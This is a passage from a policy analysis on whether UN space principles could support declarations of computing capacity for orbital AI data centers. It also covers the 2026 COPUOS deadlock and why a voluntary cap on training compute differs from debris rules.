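| Safety assessment before launch | An estimate of the most FLOP the satellite could perform in its lifetime, alone and linked to others |
| Publication of the results | A public declaration of computing capacity, with notice before launch |
| Duties fall on the state with jurisdiction and control | A named supervising state, with a contact who must answer questions |
| Warning of a possible re-entry | Warning if the operator loses control of the chips or sells them to a new owner |

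An estimate of the computation a satellite could perform over its lifetime would be more useful than a chip count alone. A satellite with 20 H100-equivalents could perform about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in five years, three times the limit in the MIRI draft agreement. Other governments would know from the estimate which satellites to ask about, although it would not show that anyone planned a banned run.

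Naming one supervising state would avoid some of the disputes that arise when several countries take part in a launch. The nuclear principles place most duties on whichever state has jurisdiction and control at the relevant time. For computing, the supervising state would also have to accept responsibility explicitly, because a satellite might not be on any state's register.

The necessity test would be much harder to copy. Almost everything an orbital data center does could be done on the ground, so a rule allowing AI chips in orbit only where nothing else would reasonably work would come close to a ban. Satellites that process their own images before sending them down might pass, but Starmind would not.

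Companies would object that a public declaration reveals their designs to competitors, and armed forces would want an exemption. States could limit the public declaration to a capacity range and give details only to the supervising government. A blanket military exemption would do more damage than this limit, because a government could then hide a large cluster by giving it to its air force.

National licensing could make such declarations binding, as it did with debris. Mondaq's *Bringing Order To Orbit*, an article for prospective operators, reports that the FCC is overhauling its satellite licensing rules, and that orbital data centers raise questions about how far its authority extends beyond radio frequencies. A condition on computing capacity would require a broader reading of that authority than a condition on debris. It would also affect companies other than SpaceX, since Mondaq's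 *Not Just Science Fiction* reports four applications to the FCC for orbital data center constellations.

### The UN space committee in 2026

COPUOS is currently poorly placed to negotiate new principles. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) describes a June session that ended without an agreed report, and therefore without an agreed agenda for 2027. The committee now has 110 members, and delegates could not even agree on the term "developing countries", which the United States had rejected in February in favor of "countries in special situations".

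Martinez lists long-term sustainability, tracking objects in orbit, the Moon and space resources among the committee's subjects, but does not mention orbital data centers. Delegates may have raised them in statements that a summary would omit. In April, Panama told the legal subcommittee that very large constellations raised doubts about whether existing rules were sufficient. Those doubts would apply to Starmind, but Panama was concerned about the number of objects, not their computing.

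Discussion has gone further outside the committee. The Secure World Foundation (2026), a research organization that observes COPUOS, held a panel in Washington on July 29 about orbital data centers and space safety. It called the event an initial conversation.

Some astronomers want to bypass COPUOS. *Millions of satellites orbiting Earth*, a Space.com article, reports that the committee could not agree to create an expert group on light pollution. The nonprofit Outer Space Institute therefore hopes that the General Assembly will ask the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the night sky and near-Earth space. The request needs only a majority of the states voting, and plans for orbital data centers have made the campaign more urgent. But the court's opinion would not be binding, and a campaign about clutter and light would not limit AI training.

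Money is another obstacle. Martinez reports that UNOOSA is struggling to keep its register of space objects up to date after budget cuts. Even a simple duty to declare computing capacity would give the office more work, and the office could not check whether the declarations were true.

### Why a voluntary cap is different

Voluntary notices are useful even if some operators refuse to give them. If 95 percent of operators declared their satellites' computing capacity, investigators could concentrate on the remaining 5 percent. Honest operators would also lose little by taking part when others did not.

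If one dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe, as MIRI believes, a compliance rate that would be excellent for debris could be a failure for a cap on training. In a hypothetical case where 20 operators could each exceed the cap, and each independently had a 95 percent chance of obeying it, 19 would comply on average, but the chance that all 20 would comply is only about 36 percent.

Developers also have less incentive to obey a voluntary cap on AI computing than satellite operators have to remove their dead satellites. Removing a satellite uses some fuel but helps to protect orbits that the operator itself uses. A developer that obeys a cap gives up a more capable model and may watch a competitor train one. The advantage of ignoring the cap grows as more developers obey it.

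If the danger instead grows gradually with the number of large training runs, each run that a developer gave up under a voluntary cap would reduce the risk a little. The cap might also allow time to negotiate a binding one. But it would still need a way to detect undeclared runs, and the UN's space principles do not give anyone the right to inspect a satellite.
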